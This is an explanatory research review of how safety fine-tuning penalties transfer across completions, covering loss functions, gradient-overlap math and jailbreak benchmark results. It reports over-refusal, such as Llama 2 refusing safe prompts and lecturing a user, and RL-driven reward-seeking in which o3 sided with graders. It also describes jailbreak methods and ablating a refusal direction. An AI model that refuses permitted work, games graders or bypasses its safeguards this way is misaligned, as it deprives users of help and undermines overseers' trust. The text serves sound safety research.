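# Does safety training suppress the concept of harm or surface patterns in text?

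## What does it mean to suppress a concept rather than a surface pattern?

In safety training, developers try to make a language model less likely to give harmful answers. They can train on only a limited number of examples, so much depends on how the model handles requests the examples didn't cover. Models often handle these requests well. For example, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, penalized models for harmful answers such as instructions for theft, and the models then also declined to explain how to build a bomb.

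There are two possible explanations for this. In concept-level suppression, the model has an internal concept of harmfulness that applies to both theft and bombs, and the penalty suppresses whatever depends on that concept. In surface-level suppression, the penalty works through wording, openings or features of the request that training examples and new cases have in common. For example, the answers about theft and bombs both open with a line such as "Here are the steps", continue as a numbered list, and may recommend a false ID. A model that has become unlikely to write such text about theft will then be unlikely to write it about bombs, whether or not a concept of harm is involved.

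Whether safety training suppresses a concept or a surface pattern affects what developers can expect from the model later. If training penalizes harmfulness itself, the model should also avoid dangers that nobody thought to include in the training set. If it penalizes only wording, the model may give the harmful answer again when the format changes, and it will also stop producing some harmless text that resembles harmful text.

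### How training lowers the probability of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a request $x$ is the product of these next-token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

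Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a penalty on an answer is a penalty on each of its tokens. The formula doesn't mark which tokens make the answer harmful, so the penalty applies to "Here" and "steps" as well as to the dangerous detail.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The trainers pick a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to what they want, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce it. Four losses matter here. In the versions below, $x$ is a harmful request, $y_h$ a harmful answer, $y_s$ a safe refusal, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the training set.

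**Refusal imitation** is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on written refusals:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x)\right]$$

This loss does not include the harmful answer. The answer becomes less likely only because probabilities add up to one, so making "Sorry" more likely as the first token makes "Sure" less likely. After the first few tokens, the loss covers only what follows "Sorry", so training changes what the model would write after "Sure, here is" only as a side effect.

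**Unlikelihood training** pushes chosen tokens down directly. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, devised it to stop models from repeating themselves. At step $t$, with a set $C^t$ of unwanted tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{t}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{c \in C^t} \log\left(1 - \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

For safety purposes, the unwanted tokens are those of $y_h$. The loss is close to zero when an unwanted token is already improbable and grows without limit as its probability approaches one. The model computes a raw score for every token and then converts the scores into probabilities. For a single unwanted token with probability $p$, the loss pushes that token's score down with strength $p$ and pushes every other token's score up in proportion to the probability that token already had. A synonym of the unwanted word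 may well become more likely as a result. If the synonym becomes less likely too, the cause must be weights that the two words share, because the loss alone pushes the synonym's score up.

**Direct preference optimization** (DPO) works on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler way to train on human preferences. In safety training the preferred answer is usually the refusal:

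$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between zero and one, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how closely the model stays to the reference. The term with the minus sign inside the brackets pushes the harmful answer down. Each training step pushes $\log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x)$ up and $\log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)$ down, with the largest steps for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the harmful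 one drops faster.

**Negative preference optimization** (NPO) keeps only the rejected half. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, designed it for unlearning, the removal of particular material from a trained model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

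The whole loss is a penalty on $y_h$. Its gradient is the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)$ multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two models are identical and $W$ is 1. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that has dropped to a thousandth of its original probability has a weight of about 0.002, so training barely pushes it down further. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 however unlikely the answer becomes, and NPO turns into gradient ascent, which maximizes the ordinary prediction loss on the unwanted text. In the experiments of Zhang, Lin and colleagues, gradient ascent soon reduced models to gibberish. A method may therefore show a very low rate of harmful output only because the model no longer writes coherent text.

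Unlikelihood, NPO and the rejected half of DPO all count as penalty training here. Experiments seldom use a penalty in isolation. The main method in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, for instance, adds together an NPO-type penalty, refusal imitation and ordinary training on harmless conversations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{penalty}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}$$

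The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the terms. The refusal term gives the model something to write in place of the harmful answer, and the harmless conversations keep it from refusing everything. Because training combines these with the penalty, a good result for the mixture does not by itself show that the penalty works.

### Concepts, directions and probes

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can recognize across contexts. They add that it need not match any category that people have named. A model might have no concept of harmfulness but have one for "crimes with instructions" or "things assistants turn down".

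Researchers look for such units in the activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. They can treat the list of activations at each layer and token position as a point in a space of many dimensions, where a direction is a vector. If activations for harmful requests tend to lie further along some direction than activations for harmless ones, that direction is a candidate harmfulness direction.

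The simplest way to find one is to subtract averages. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took the mean activation $\mu$ over harmful requests and the mean $\nu$ over harmless ones, at a given layer and token position, and computed

$$r = \mu - \nu$$

The subtraction picks up every average difference between the two sets of requests. If the harmful set mentions weapons more often, or has more sentences that begin with "Write a tutorial", the vector will contain some of that too. A direction built this way from ordinary data can therefore mix the concept of harm with its usual wording, the two things we are trying to distinguish.

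A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector and $w$ and $b$ are fitted to labelled examples. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to separate toxic from non-toxic comments, then used its vector $w$ as a toxicity direction.

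With a direction in hand, researchers can intervene. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs, or subtracts one. Ablation removes it. For a direction $\hat{r}$ of length one, the two operations on an activation $h$ are

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{r} \quad \text{(steering)}, \qquad h' = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}h \quad \text{(ablation)}$$

The product $\hat{r}^{\top}h$ measures how far $h$ extends along the direction, and ablation subtracts exactly that much. (Researchers also use "ablation" for switching off neurons or weights.) When Yang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of their toxicity vector, the models produced less toxic text, so the vector had some effect on behavior. A good score on labelled comments could not have established this.

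### Predictions that can fail

Tests of safety training rely on jailbreaks, which are prompts or manipulations that get a safety-trained model to comply with a harmful request. A jailbreak may be a role-play, a string of characters found by automated search, or a prefilled opening, where the attacker writes the first words of the answer and the model continues. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer under a given jailbreak. Another model usually judges the answers, so that model's mistakes affect the rate. The classifier that Zhang, Yang and colleagues used had a reported accuracy of about 94.5%.

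The opposite failure is over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. For example, it pairs a question about how to kill a Python process with one about killing a person. Llama 2, with its default instructions from 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, and in one case it lectured a user who wanted to buy a can of coke. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. This mechanism is surface-level, but it operates on requests. Penalty training acts on answers, so a full test also needs harmless answers that read like harmful ones.

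Suppose a developer penalizes a set of harmful answers and then measures how far the probability of other texts has dropped. If the training suppressed the concept of harm, the probability should drop a lot for texts that do the same kind of harm with new words, a new opening and a new layout, but hardly at all for harmless texts that reuse the old wording. If it suppressed surface patterns, the harmless lookalikes should become improbable and the reworded harmful texts should be almost unaffected. Harmful answers that stay probable after a change of opening would therefore count against the concept-level account for that model, while harmless lookalikes that keep their probability would count against the surface-level account.

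Transfer from theft to bomb-making doesn't show whether training suppressed the concept of harm or a surface pattern, because the new answers are harmful and also resemble the old ones. The informative cases are those where only one of these is true. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) separates harm from wording in requests and finds that refusal mostly tracks actual harm, and tracks alarming vocabulary less closely.

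That mixed answer is probably typical. One reason to treat the two explanations as ends of a scale is that surface resemblance comes in degrees. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines harmless parts of harmful training requests, such as phrases that ask for help, which can come to trigger refusals. The refusal rate fell as the researchers reworded these phrases further from the originals. A model that reacted only to exact strings would have stopped refusing at the first rewording.

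There is also a range between surface patterns and concepts. "Use a false ID" is a string of tokens, but it is also a step in a plan, one that can be worded in many ways and occurs in many crimes. A penalty that suppresses this step in every paraphrase covers something broader than wording but narrower than harmfulness. Broader still are whole types of crime, then instructions for wrongdoing in general, and finally harm of any kind, including a biased hiring recommendation that contains no instructions. Different parts of one model's suppression may fall at different points in this range.

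The training data can affect how far a model suppresses the concept of harm rather than a surface pattern. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment with 256 harmful requests and five risky words: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. The researchers made five versions of the training set. In each, they added an explicit refusal statement only to the roughly 51 answers whose requests contained one chosen word. The other answers gave a rationale without a refusal statement. The researchers then tested each model on harmless requests containing the five words, to see whether the refusal statement had made it associate the chosen word with refusal. Every training request is harmful, and the versions differ only in which word is paired with the refusal statement.

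### Two accounts in between

Some accounts fit at neither end. One is that safety training installs a general refusal switch. When the model detects the kind of request it should turn down, the switch triggers a refusal, but the model's ability to write the harmful answer is unchanged. The main evidence comes from Arditi and colleagues, who found one direction in a range of open chat models that controlled refusal. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Because the switch is general, this account predicts broad transfer, as concept-level suppression does. Unlike concept-level suppression, it also predicts that the harmful answer will come back in full once something bypasses the switch.

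Describing refusal as a single switch is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and finds that they point different ways, with safety refusals closer to one another than to refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests. Yet steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports evidence that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a refusal direction is not a substitute for a harmfulness direction.

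The other intermediate account is that penalties suppress a general style of compliant answer, with its cheerful opening, numbered steps and readiness to go along with whatever the user wants. Because this style occurs across many topics, suppressing it would transfer widely, even though the style has no particular tie to harm. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) supplies the first few tokens of answers by Olmo-3-7B, a base model with no training as an assistant, and finds that different openings change how often it refuses and how often it answers harmfully. An opening that begins with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" brings the model closer to the selective refusals of the trained versions.

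The evidence is weaker for a broader form of the style account, in which harmful compliance comes from a general eagerness to please. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tests this by training models to be less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. In the larger model, sycophancy fell by 62.0% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, while refusal rose by only 2.1%. In a smaller model, refusal fell. If eagerness to please were the main source of harmful answers, refusal should have risen far more. The result doesn't rule out the narrower version, in which the penalty acts on the form of the answer.

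The four accounts give different predictions for the same tests:

| Test after penalty training | Concept-level | Surface-level | Refusal switch | Answer style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kind of harm, new wording | Harmful answer becomes unlikely | Little change | Model refuses | Unlikely only in the familiar style |
| Harmful answer after the attacker supplies the opening | Stays unlikely | Returns unless the rest resembles training text | Returns | Returns in part |
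| Harmful content as a poem or a dialogue | Becomes unlikely | Little change | Model refuses | Little change |
| Harmless answer that reads like a training example | Little change | Becomes unlikely | Little change unless the request trips the switch | Becomes unlikely |

### Representation, mechanism and robustness

Discussions of safety training often conflate three questions that need separate evidence: whether the model represents harmfulness at all, whether training acts through that representation, and whether the result holds up under attack.

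If a simple probe can tell harmful from harmless text, even when the wording gives no clue, then the information is present in the model's activations. Barez and colleagues consider this a proper use of probing, but not the further inference that the model uses the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows that the two can differ in practice. It breaks activations down into many smaller features and compares those a probe relies on with those the model's output is sensitive to. Removing the features common to both lists flipped the model's output far more often than removing an equal number that only the probe relied on. Many of the probe's features affected its classification but not the model's behavior.

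It is harder to show that training acts through a representation, because that is a claim about a change between two models. A base model may already distinguish harmful from harmless text before any safety training. A penalty could then lower the probability of "Here are the steps" without changing that distinction, and a probe for harmfulness would score equally well before and after. To show that the penalty works through the model's representation of harmfulness, one has to intervene, for example by removing the harmfulness direction and checking whether the model still suppresses new harmful answers. *HARC* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions, which would be unnecessary if ordinary safety training already coupled them firmly.

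Attack success rates measure robustness, which does not show whether a model's safety mechanism uses a concept of harm. Jailbreaks phrase requests in very different ways, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out that the answers they seek look much the same. A penalty on the common wording of those answers could therefore stop many jailbreaks without involving a concept of harm. A mechanism that does use a concept may also be fragile. If it depends on one direction, anyone who has the model's weights can edit that direction out, as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal.

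## Why would penalizing some completions lower the probability of others?

A language model uses shared weights to compute the probabilities of different answers, so a training step that makes an answer about theft less likely usually also changes the probability of an answer about bombs. A short calculation gives the size and direction of that change.

### The effect of one training step

For each weight in the model, one can calculate how fast the log-probability of a completion (the answer that follows a request) would change if that weight increased slightly. The list of these numbers, one per weight, is the completion's gradient:

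$$g(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A penalty on a harmful training completion $y_u$ moves the weights a small distance against its gradient:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g(y_u)$$

The step size $\eta$ includes any weighting that comes from the loss, such as the factor $W$ in NPO. To find the effect on an unseen completion $y_o$, multiply how far each weight moved by how strongly $y_o$ depends on it, and add up the results:

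$$\log \pi_{\theta'}(y_o \mid x_o) - \log \pi_\theta(y_o \mid x_o) \approx g(y_o) \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = -\eta\; g(y_o) \cdot g(y_u)$$

So the change is proportional to the inner product, or overlap, of the two gradients. The unseen completion becomes less likely if the overlap is positive and more likely if it is negative. The penalized completion itself always becomes less likely, because the overlap of a gradient with itself is a sum of squares. The formula has no term for harmfulness, which matters only to the extent that harmful completions depend on the same weights in the same way.

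Suppose a gradient had just three entries: one for the concept of harm, one for the wording of the training answers and one for some other wording. The penalized completion has the gradient (2, 1, 0) in a model where the concept dominates, and (1, 2, 0) in a model where the training wording dominates. Its overlap with itself is 5 in both models, so each fraction below gives an unseen completion's fall relative to that of the penalized one.

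| Unseen completion | Gradient if the concept dominates | Fall | Gradient if the wording dominates | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harm, training wording | (2, 1, 0) | 5/5 | (1, 2, 0) | 5/5 |
| New harm, other wording | (2, 0, 1) | 4/5 | (1, 0, 2) | 1/5 |
| Harmless, training wording | (0, 1, 0) | 1/5 | (0, 2, 0) | 4/5 |

Testing on new harms in familiar wording can't distinguish the two models, and neither can the transfer from theft to bomb-making. The dispute between the concept-level and surface-level accounts is about which one real models resemble, and the answer may vary by model.

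Real gradients have billions of entries, and none is labeled "concept" or "wording". The formula also holds only for a single small step. Over thousands of steps the gradients change, and common optimizers rescale each weight's update, which gives some entries more influence than they have in a plain inner product.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, separate the part of this effect that comes from the loss from the part that comes from the model. Take one step of training on a token $y$ after a request $x$. The log-probabilities of all possible next tokens after another request $x'$ then change by

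$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') = -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y) + \mathcal{O}(\eta^2)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the push that the loss gives to each token's raw score at the trained position. $\mathcal{K}$ holds the overlaps between the gradients of the two requests' raw scores, so it measures how much a push on one request's scores carries over to the other's. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probabilities, and the last term is an error that shrinks with the square of the step size.

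The loss affects the update only through $\mathcal{G}$. Imitating a token and penalizing it at the same position therefore affect other completions through the same $\mathcal{K}$, with opposite signs. A single step of penalty training can't target concepts any more directly than a step of imitation can.

The model's final layer shows what $\mathcal{K}$ can depend on. This layer turns the activations at a position, a vector $h$, into a raw score for every token. Consider only the weights of this layer, and compare token $v$ in one context with token $v'$ in another. The overlap of their gradients is

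$$\left[(e_v - \pi) \cdot (e_{v'} - \pi')\right] \times \left[h \cdot h'\right]$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the lists of next-token probabilities in the two contexts, and $e_v$ is a list with a one for token $v$ and zeros elsewhere. The left bracket depends on whether the contexts share plausible next tokens, and the right bracket depends on whether the model's internal states are similar. If the contexts share no plausible next tokens, the left bracket is close to zero, and the final layer transfers almost no suppression, even if both internal states clearly encode harm. Suppression of entirely different tokens has to come through the earlier layers, which compute $h$.

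Transfer through shared wording also occurs in ordinary fine-tuning. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* proposes that this transfer explains some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned from the answer to another.

### Penalties reach positions that refusals don't

If the effects of imitation and penalties spread through the same overlaps, a difference in their results may come from the text that precedes the tokens they train the model on. Both methods train the model's prediction of the first token after the request. After that, imitating refusals trains predictions that follow part of a refusal, while penalizing harmful answers trains predictions that follow part of a harmful answer. These later predictions share the same preceding text only if the refusal and the harmful answer begin with the same words.

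A penalty on a 200-token harmful answer acts at all 200 positions, 199 of which come after the answer has begun. Training a model to imitate refusals can affect those 199 positions only through their overlap with positions inside refusals.

When an attacker supplies the first words of a harmful answer, the model has to continue from the middle of one. Penalty training covers that situation, but training only on imitating refusals does not. A penalty-trained model may therefore resist the attack better for that reason alone, regardless of whether it learned to suppress the concept of harm or surface patterns. To rule this out, researchers can compare penalty training with imitation training in which the refusals come after a harmful opening.

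Studies that look only at the first token miss this difference. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, applies Ren and Sutherland's formula to the first token of the answer because whole sequences are more complex to analyze. That works for studying whether a model begins to refuse, but it provides little evidence about what the model would write after starting a harmful answer.

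However, training at a position inside a harmful answer doesn't guarantee a safe continuation. Penalizing one token shifts some of its probability to other tokens, which may also continue the harmful answer.

### Where the removed probability goes

Suppose a model has written "To force the lock, use a" and is choosing among four tools. Penalizing the log-probability of one tool lowers its raw score by one minus its probability and raises each other tool's score by that other tool's own probability. The table shows one such step, applied directly to the raw scores and made large enough for the changes to be visible.

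| Next word | Before | After a penalty on "magnet" | After a penalty on "screwdriver" |
|---|---|---|---|
| screwdriver | 60% | 68.3% | 43.9% |
| drill | 30% | 25.3% | 44.2% |
| hairpin | 9% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| magnet | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Penalizing "screwdriver", the most likely completion, raises the probability of all three alternatives, but penalizing "magnet", which was already unlikely, raises only the probability of "screwdriver". In the second case, "magnet" loses less than one percentage point while "screwdriver" gains more than eight. Most of that gain comes from "drill" and "hairpin", which the penalty didn't target.

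Ren and Sutherland use what they call the squeezing effect to explain why running DPO for too long can make even the preferred answers less likely. The effect arises in off-policy training, where the answers come from a fixed dataset and not from the current model, so both the preferred and the rejected answer may already be improbable. Pushing the rejected answer down further moves probability to whatever the model was already most likely to write, and the preferred answer becomes less likely too.

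Later work examines when this happens. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, traces the effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability. The DPO loss on a pair with such an answer is small, but training often still pushes the answer's probability down further. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* finds that penalty updates make errors grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply.

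The effect depends on the penalty. Unlikelihood training pushes only weakly on unlikely tokens, so it would barely have changed the probability of "magnet", whereas NPO would have started at full strength.

In safety training, the effect of a penalty depends on which word is already most likely at each position. If "Sorry" is the most likely first word, penalizing "Sure" makes refusal even more likely. The model may then refuse other requests more often too, without having learned anything new about harm. In the middle of a harmful answer, the most likely word probably continues the answer in another way, so shifting probability to it would leave the answer about as dangerous as before. A fall in the probability of the penalized text is therefore weak evidence of safety, and researchers also have to check what the model writes instead.

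### When training to refuse reduces refusals

In DPO, the penalty comes together with a push toward a preferred answer. One step moves the weights along $g(y_s) - g(y_h)$, the preferred answer's gradient minus the rejected one's, so any feature that the two answers share equally cancels out. The change in the preferred answer itself is proportional to

$$\|g(y_s)\|^2 - g(y_s) \cdot g(y_h)$$

The preferred answer becomes less likely whenever the dot product of its gradient with the rejected answer's gradient is larger than the dot product of its gradient with itself. For example, if the preferred gradient is (1, 0) and the rejected gradient is (2, 1), the preferred answer's log-probability changes in proportion to 1 − 2 = −1. The rejected answer's log-probability falls by more, so the loss still improves.

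In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". They consider it benign if the probability goes to equally good answers and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. In their simplest experiments, they trained a model on a single prompt, with one word preferred over another. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

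This happens because of the final layer, where each token has its own vector of weights, which often reflects the token's meaning. With a single prompt and single-token answers, training raises the probability of tokens whose vectors align with the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction removes much of what the two words have in common, including negation, so the result can point toward words that have little to do with "No" or mean the opposite. The experiment also shows that a penalty can affect tokens other than the one it targets, since penalizing "Never" helped lower the probability of "No", which training was meant to raise.

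For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure they call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A hidden embedding is the vector $h$ from the final-layer formula above. If $H_s$ is the sum of these vectors over all positions in the preferred answer and $H_r$ the sum over the rejected one, then

$$\text{CHES} = H_s \cdot H_r - \|H_s\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the expression for the change in the preferred answer's probability, with the sign reversed and embeddings in place of gradients. A high score predicts that the probability will fall. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that training can adjust every embedding freely, so Razin and colleagues tested the score on real training runs. They ranked the answer pairs in a general preference dataset by score, took five groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking, and trained a separate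 model on each. The probability of the preferred answers fell more in groups with higher scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall.

This result favors the model's internal similarity over literal similarity of text, but it doesn't show that this internal similarity is conceptual. For Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the inner products between embeddings of different answers in that dataset were positive, so the score partly reflects length, and pairs with a longer rejected answer tended to score higher. The experiment also compares two answers to the same prompt, whereas the dispute over safety training is about transfer between different requests.

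The safety experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. For each unsafe prompt, the researchers sampled two answers from each model and used another model to label each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it was preferred, and otherwise a reward model chose between them. The researchers then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

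The training was meant to increase refusals, but Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. For more than 70% of the requests, both sampled answers had been refusals, so most of the training penalized one refusal in favor of another. Because both answers had the features that make an answer a refusal, the effects on those features largely canceled out, and probability moved to answers that complied.

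When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose. Adding an imitation term to the DPO loss also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised them less than filtering did. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers.

The experiment was in effect penalty training against refusals. Penalizing particular refusals reduced refusal in general, including on new requests. But refusals are similar in both wording and purpose, so the models may have lost some general tendency to refuse, or may only have become less likely to produce the usual apologetic phrases. We can't tell which from the refusal rates.

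### When the model generates its own training answers

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training raises the good ones and lowers the bad ones. A basic version of the update for a sampled answer $y$ is

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,(R - \bar{R})\, g(y)$$

where $R$ is the answer's reward and $\bar{R}$ the average reward. For an answer below the average, this is a penalty step like the one at the start of this section, and it spreads to other answers through the same gradient overlaps.

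RL differs in which answers it penalizes. The model mostly samples answers to which it assigns high probability, so RL penalties tend to resemble the one on "screwdriver", which spread probability among several alternatives. The squeezing effect should therefore be weaker. Ren and Sutherland's framework also offers an explanation for why DPO works better with the model's own samples. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common RL method that compares answers to the same prompt. In this method, the training answers change at every iteration, and the effective step size varies from token to token.

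Razin and colleagues' safety experiment shows that using the model's own answers is not enough to prevent displacement. They sampled their answer pairs from the model they were training, though only once, at the start. Displacement still occurred because the two answers in most pairs were too similar.

Once a model reliably refuses a request, it rarely samples harmful answers to it, so RL has little left to penalize. From then on RL, like refusal imitation, trains the model almost entirely at positions inside refusals. RL never directly penalizes a harmful answer that the model never sampled, so only transfer from other answers can have made that answer less likely.

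How widely a behavior transfers also affects whether RL selects it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make some model traits more common during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, training on more varied tasks favors strategies that work across many of them. Seeking reward is one such strategy, because a model that works out what the grader rewards can use the same approach on every task.

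An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. In each environment, the simulated model either reasons about the grader (reward-seeking) or relies on a local skill, and practice in one environment carries over in part to similar ones. As the number of environments grows, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare. This result assumes that reward-seeking gives better results on average at the outset and transfers at least as well as the local skills. The toy model also ignores that getting better at a task could help models whether or not they seek reward, an omission its author considers probably unrealistic.

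Reward-seeking doesn't always appear in practice. In July 2026, a team from Apollo and OpenAI reported that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in an RL run sided more with what they believed the grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect.

The reasoning about variety also applies to penalties on harmful answers. Suppose the imaginary model in which wording dominates is penalized for 20 harmful answers, each in a different wording. Each answer has a concept entry of 1 and an entry of 2 for its own wording, so its total overlap with the penalized answers is 24 (5 with itself and 1 with each of the other 19). A harmful answer in a new wording overlaps by 1 with each of the 20, for a total of 20, so it falls by 5/6 as much as the penalized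 answers. A harmless answer in one of the training wordings overlaps by 4 with one penalized answer and by 0 with the rest, so it falls by only 1/6 as much. With a single training wording, these fractions were 1/5 and 4/5.

A model that responds mainly to wording can still suppress many kinds of harmful answers if its training data is varied enough. But the penalties add up for every feature the penalized answers share, which may include more than harm. If all 20 answers are numbered lists of instructions, the model also becomes less likely to write such lists, even harmless ones.

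## Do penalties on harmful completions transfer further than imitated refusals?

Penalty training usually protects a model against jailbreaks much better than refusal imitation does, even on requests that weren't in the training set. The advantage is smaller for requests without a jailbreak, and in one case imitation worked where DPO failed. *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, by Zhang and colleagues, has the most detailed comparison. It uses the term "ripple effect" for cases where penalizing some harmful answers also suppresses harmful answers on other subjects.

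### The ripple-effect experiment

Zhang and colleagues randomly split the 200 standard harmful requests in HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on language models, into 100 for training and 100 for testing. For each training request, GPT-4o wrote a refusal with reasons, and an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 wrote a harmful answer. The researchers checked these texts by hand and added 1,000 harmless conversations. The training data contained no jailbreaks.

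They then trained two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in six ways. One was SFT, which trained the model to imitate the refusals. Two used DPO to compare the refusals with the harmful answers, one with a large β and one with a small β. The DPO loss multiplies the gap between the two answers by β, so with a small β the gap must grow much wider before the loss levels off. Another method, based on NPO, which the researchers call Safe Unlearning, combined refusal imitation with a penalty on the harmful answers.

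The remaining two methods change activations directly. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains the activations on harmful answers to match a random vector, and circuit breakers train them to be at right angles to their original values. Both methods keep the activations on harmless text close to their original values, and neither uses written refusals. The researchers also trained each model on the harmless conversations alone as a baseline.

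They sent the test requests in plain form, in ten hand-written jailbreaks, with a prefilled opening, and through several automated attacks. One of these attacks, PAIR, uses another language model to keep rewriting the request to find a version that works. The table shows results for the 100 unseen requests, with Mistral before the slash and Llama after it. Over-refusal is the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused, and all columns except perplexity are percentages.

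| Training | Plain request | Hand-written jailbreaks | PAIR | Prefilled opening | Perplexity of harmful answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations only | 67.0 / 25.0 | 74.2 / 67.8 | 73.0 / 80.0 | 92.0 / 87.0 | 1.84 / 1.71 | 2.8 / 4.0 |
| SFT | 34.0 / 17.0 | 27.3 / 54.3 | 65.0 / 69.0 | 85.0 / 88.0 | 1.96 / 1.74 | 5.6 / 4.4 |
| DPO, large β | 0 / 0 | 7.7 / 24.1 | 41.0 / 48.0 | 0 / 12.0 | 39.9 / 2.2 | 17.6 / 8.8 |
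| DPO, small β | 0 / 0 | 0.4 / 0.2 | 25.0 / 14.0 | 0 / 0 | 17 million / 860,000 | 24.4 / 35.6 |
| RMU | 2.0 / 0 | 14.6 / 0.5 | 52.0 / 9.0 | 3.0 / 0 | 4,600 / 34,000 | 2.0 / 11.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 0 / 0 | 7.4 / 3.9 | 19.0 / 7.0 | 0 / 0 | 22,000 / 1.8 million | 10.0 / 5.2 |
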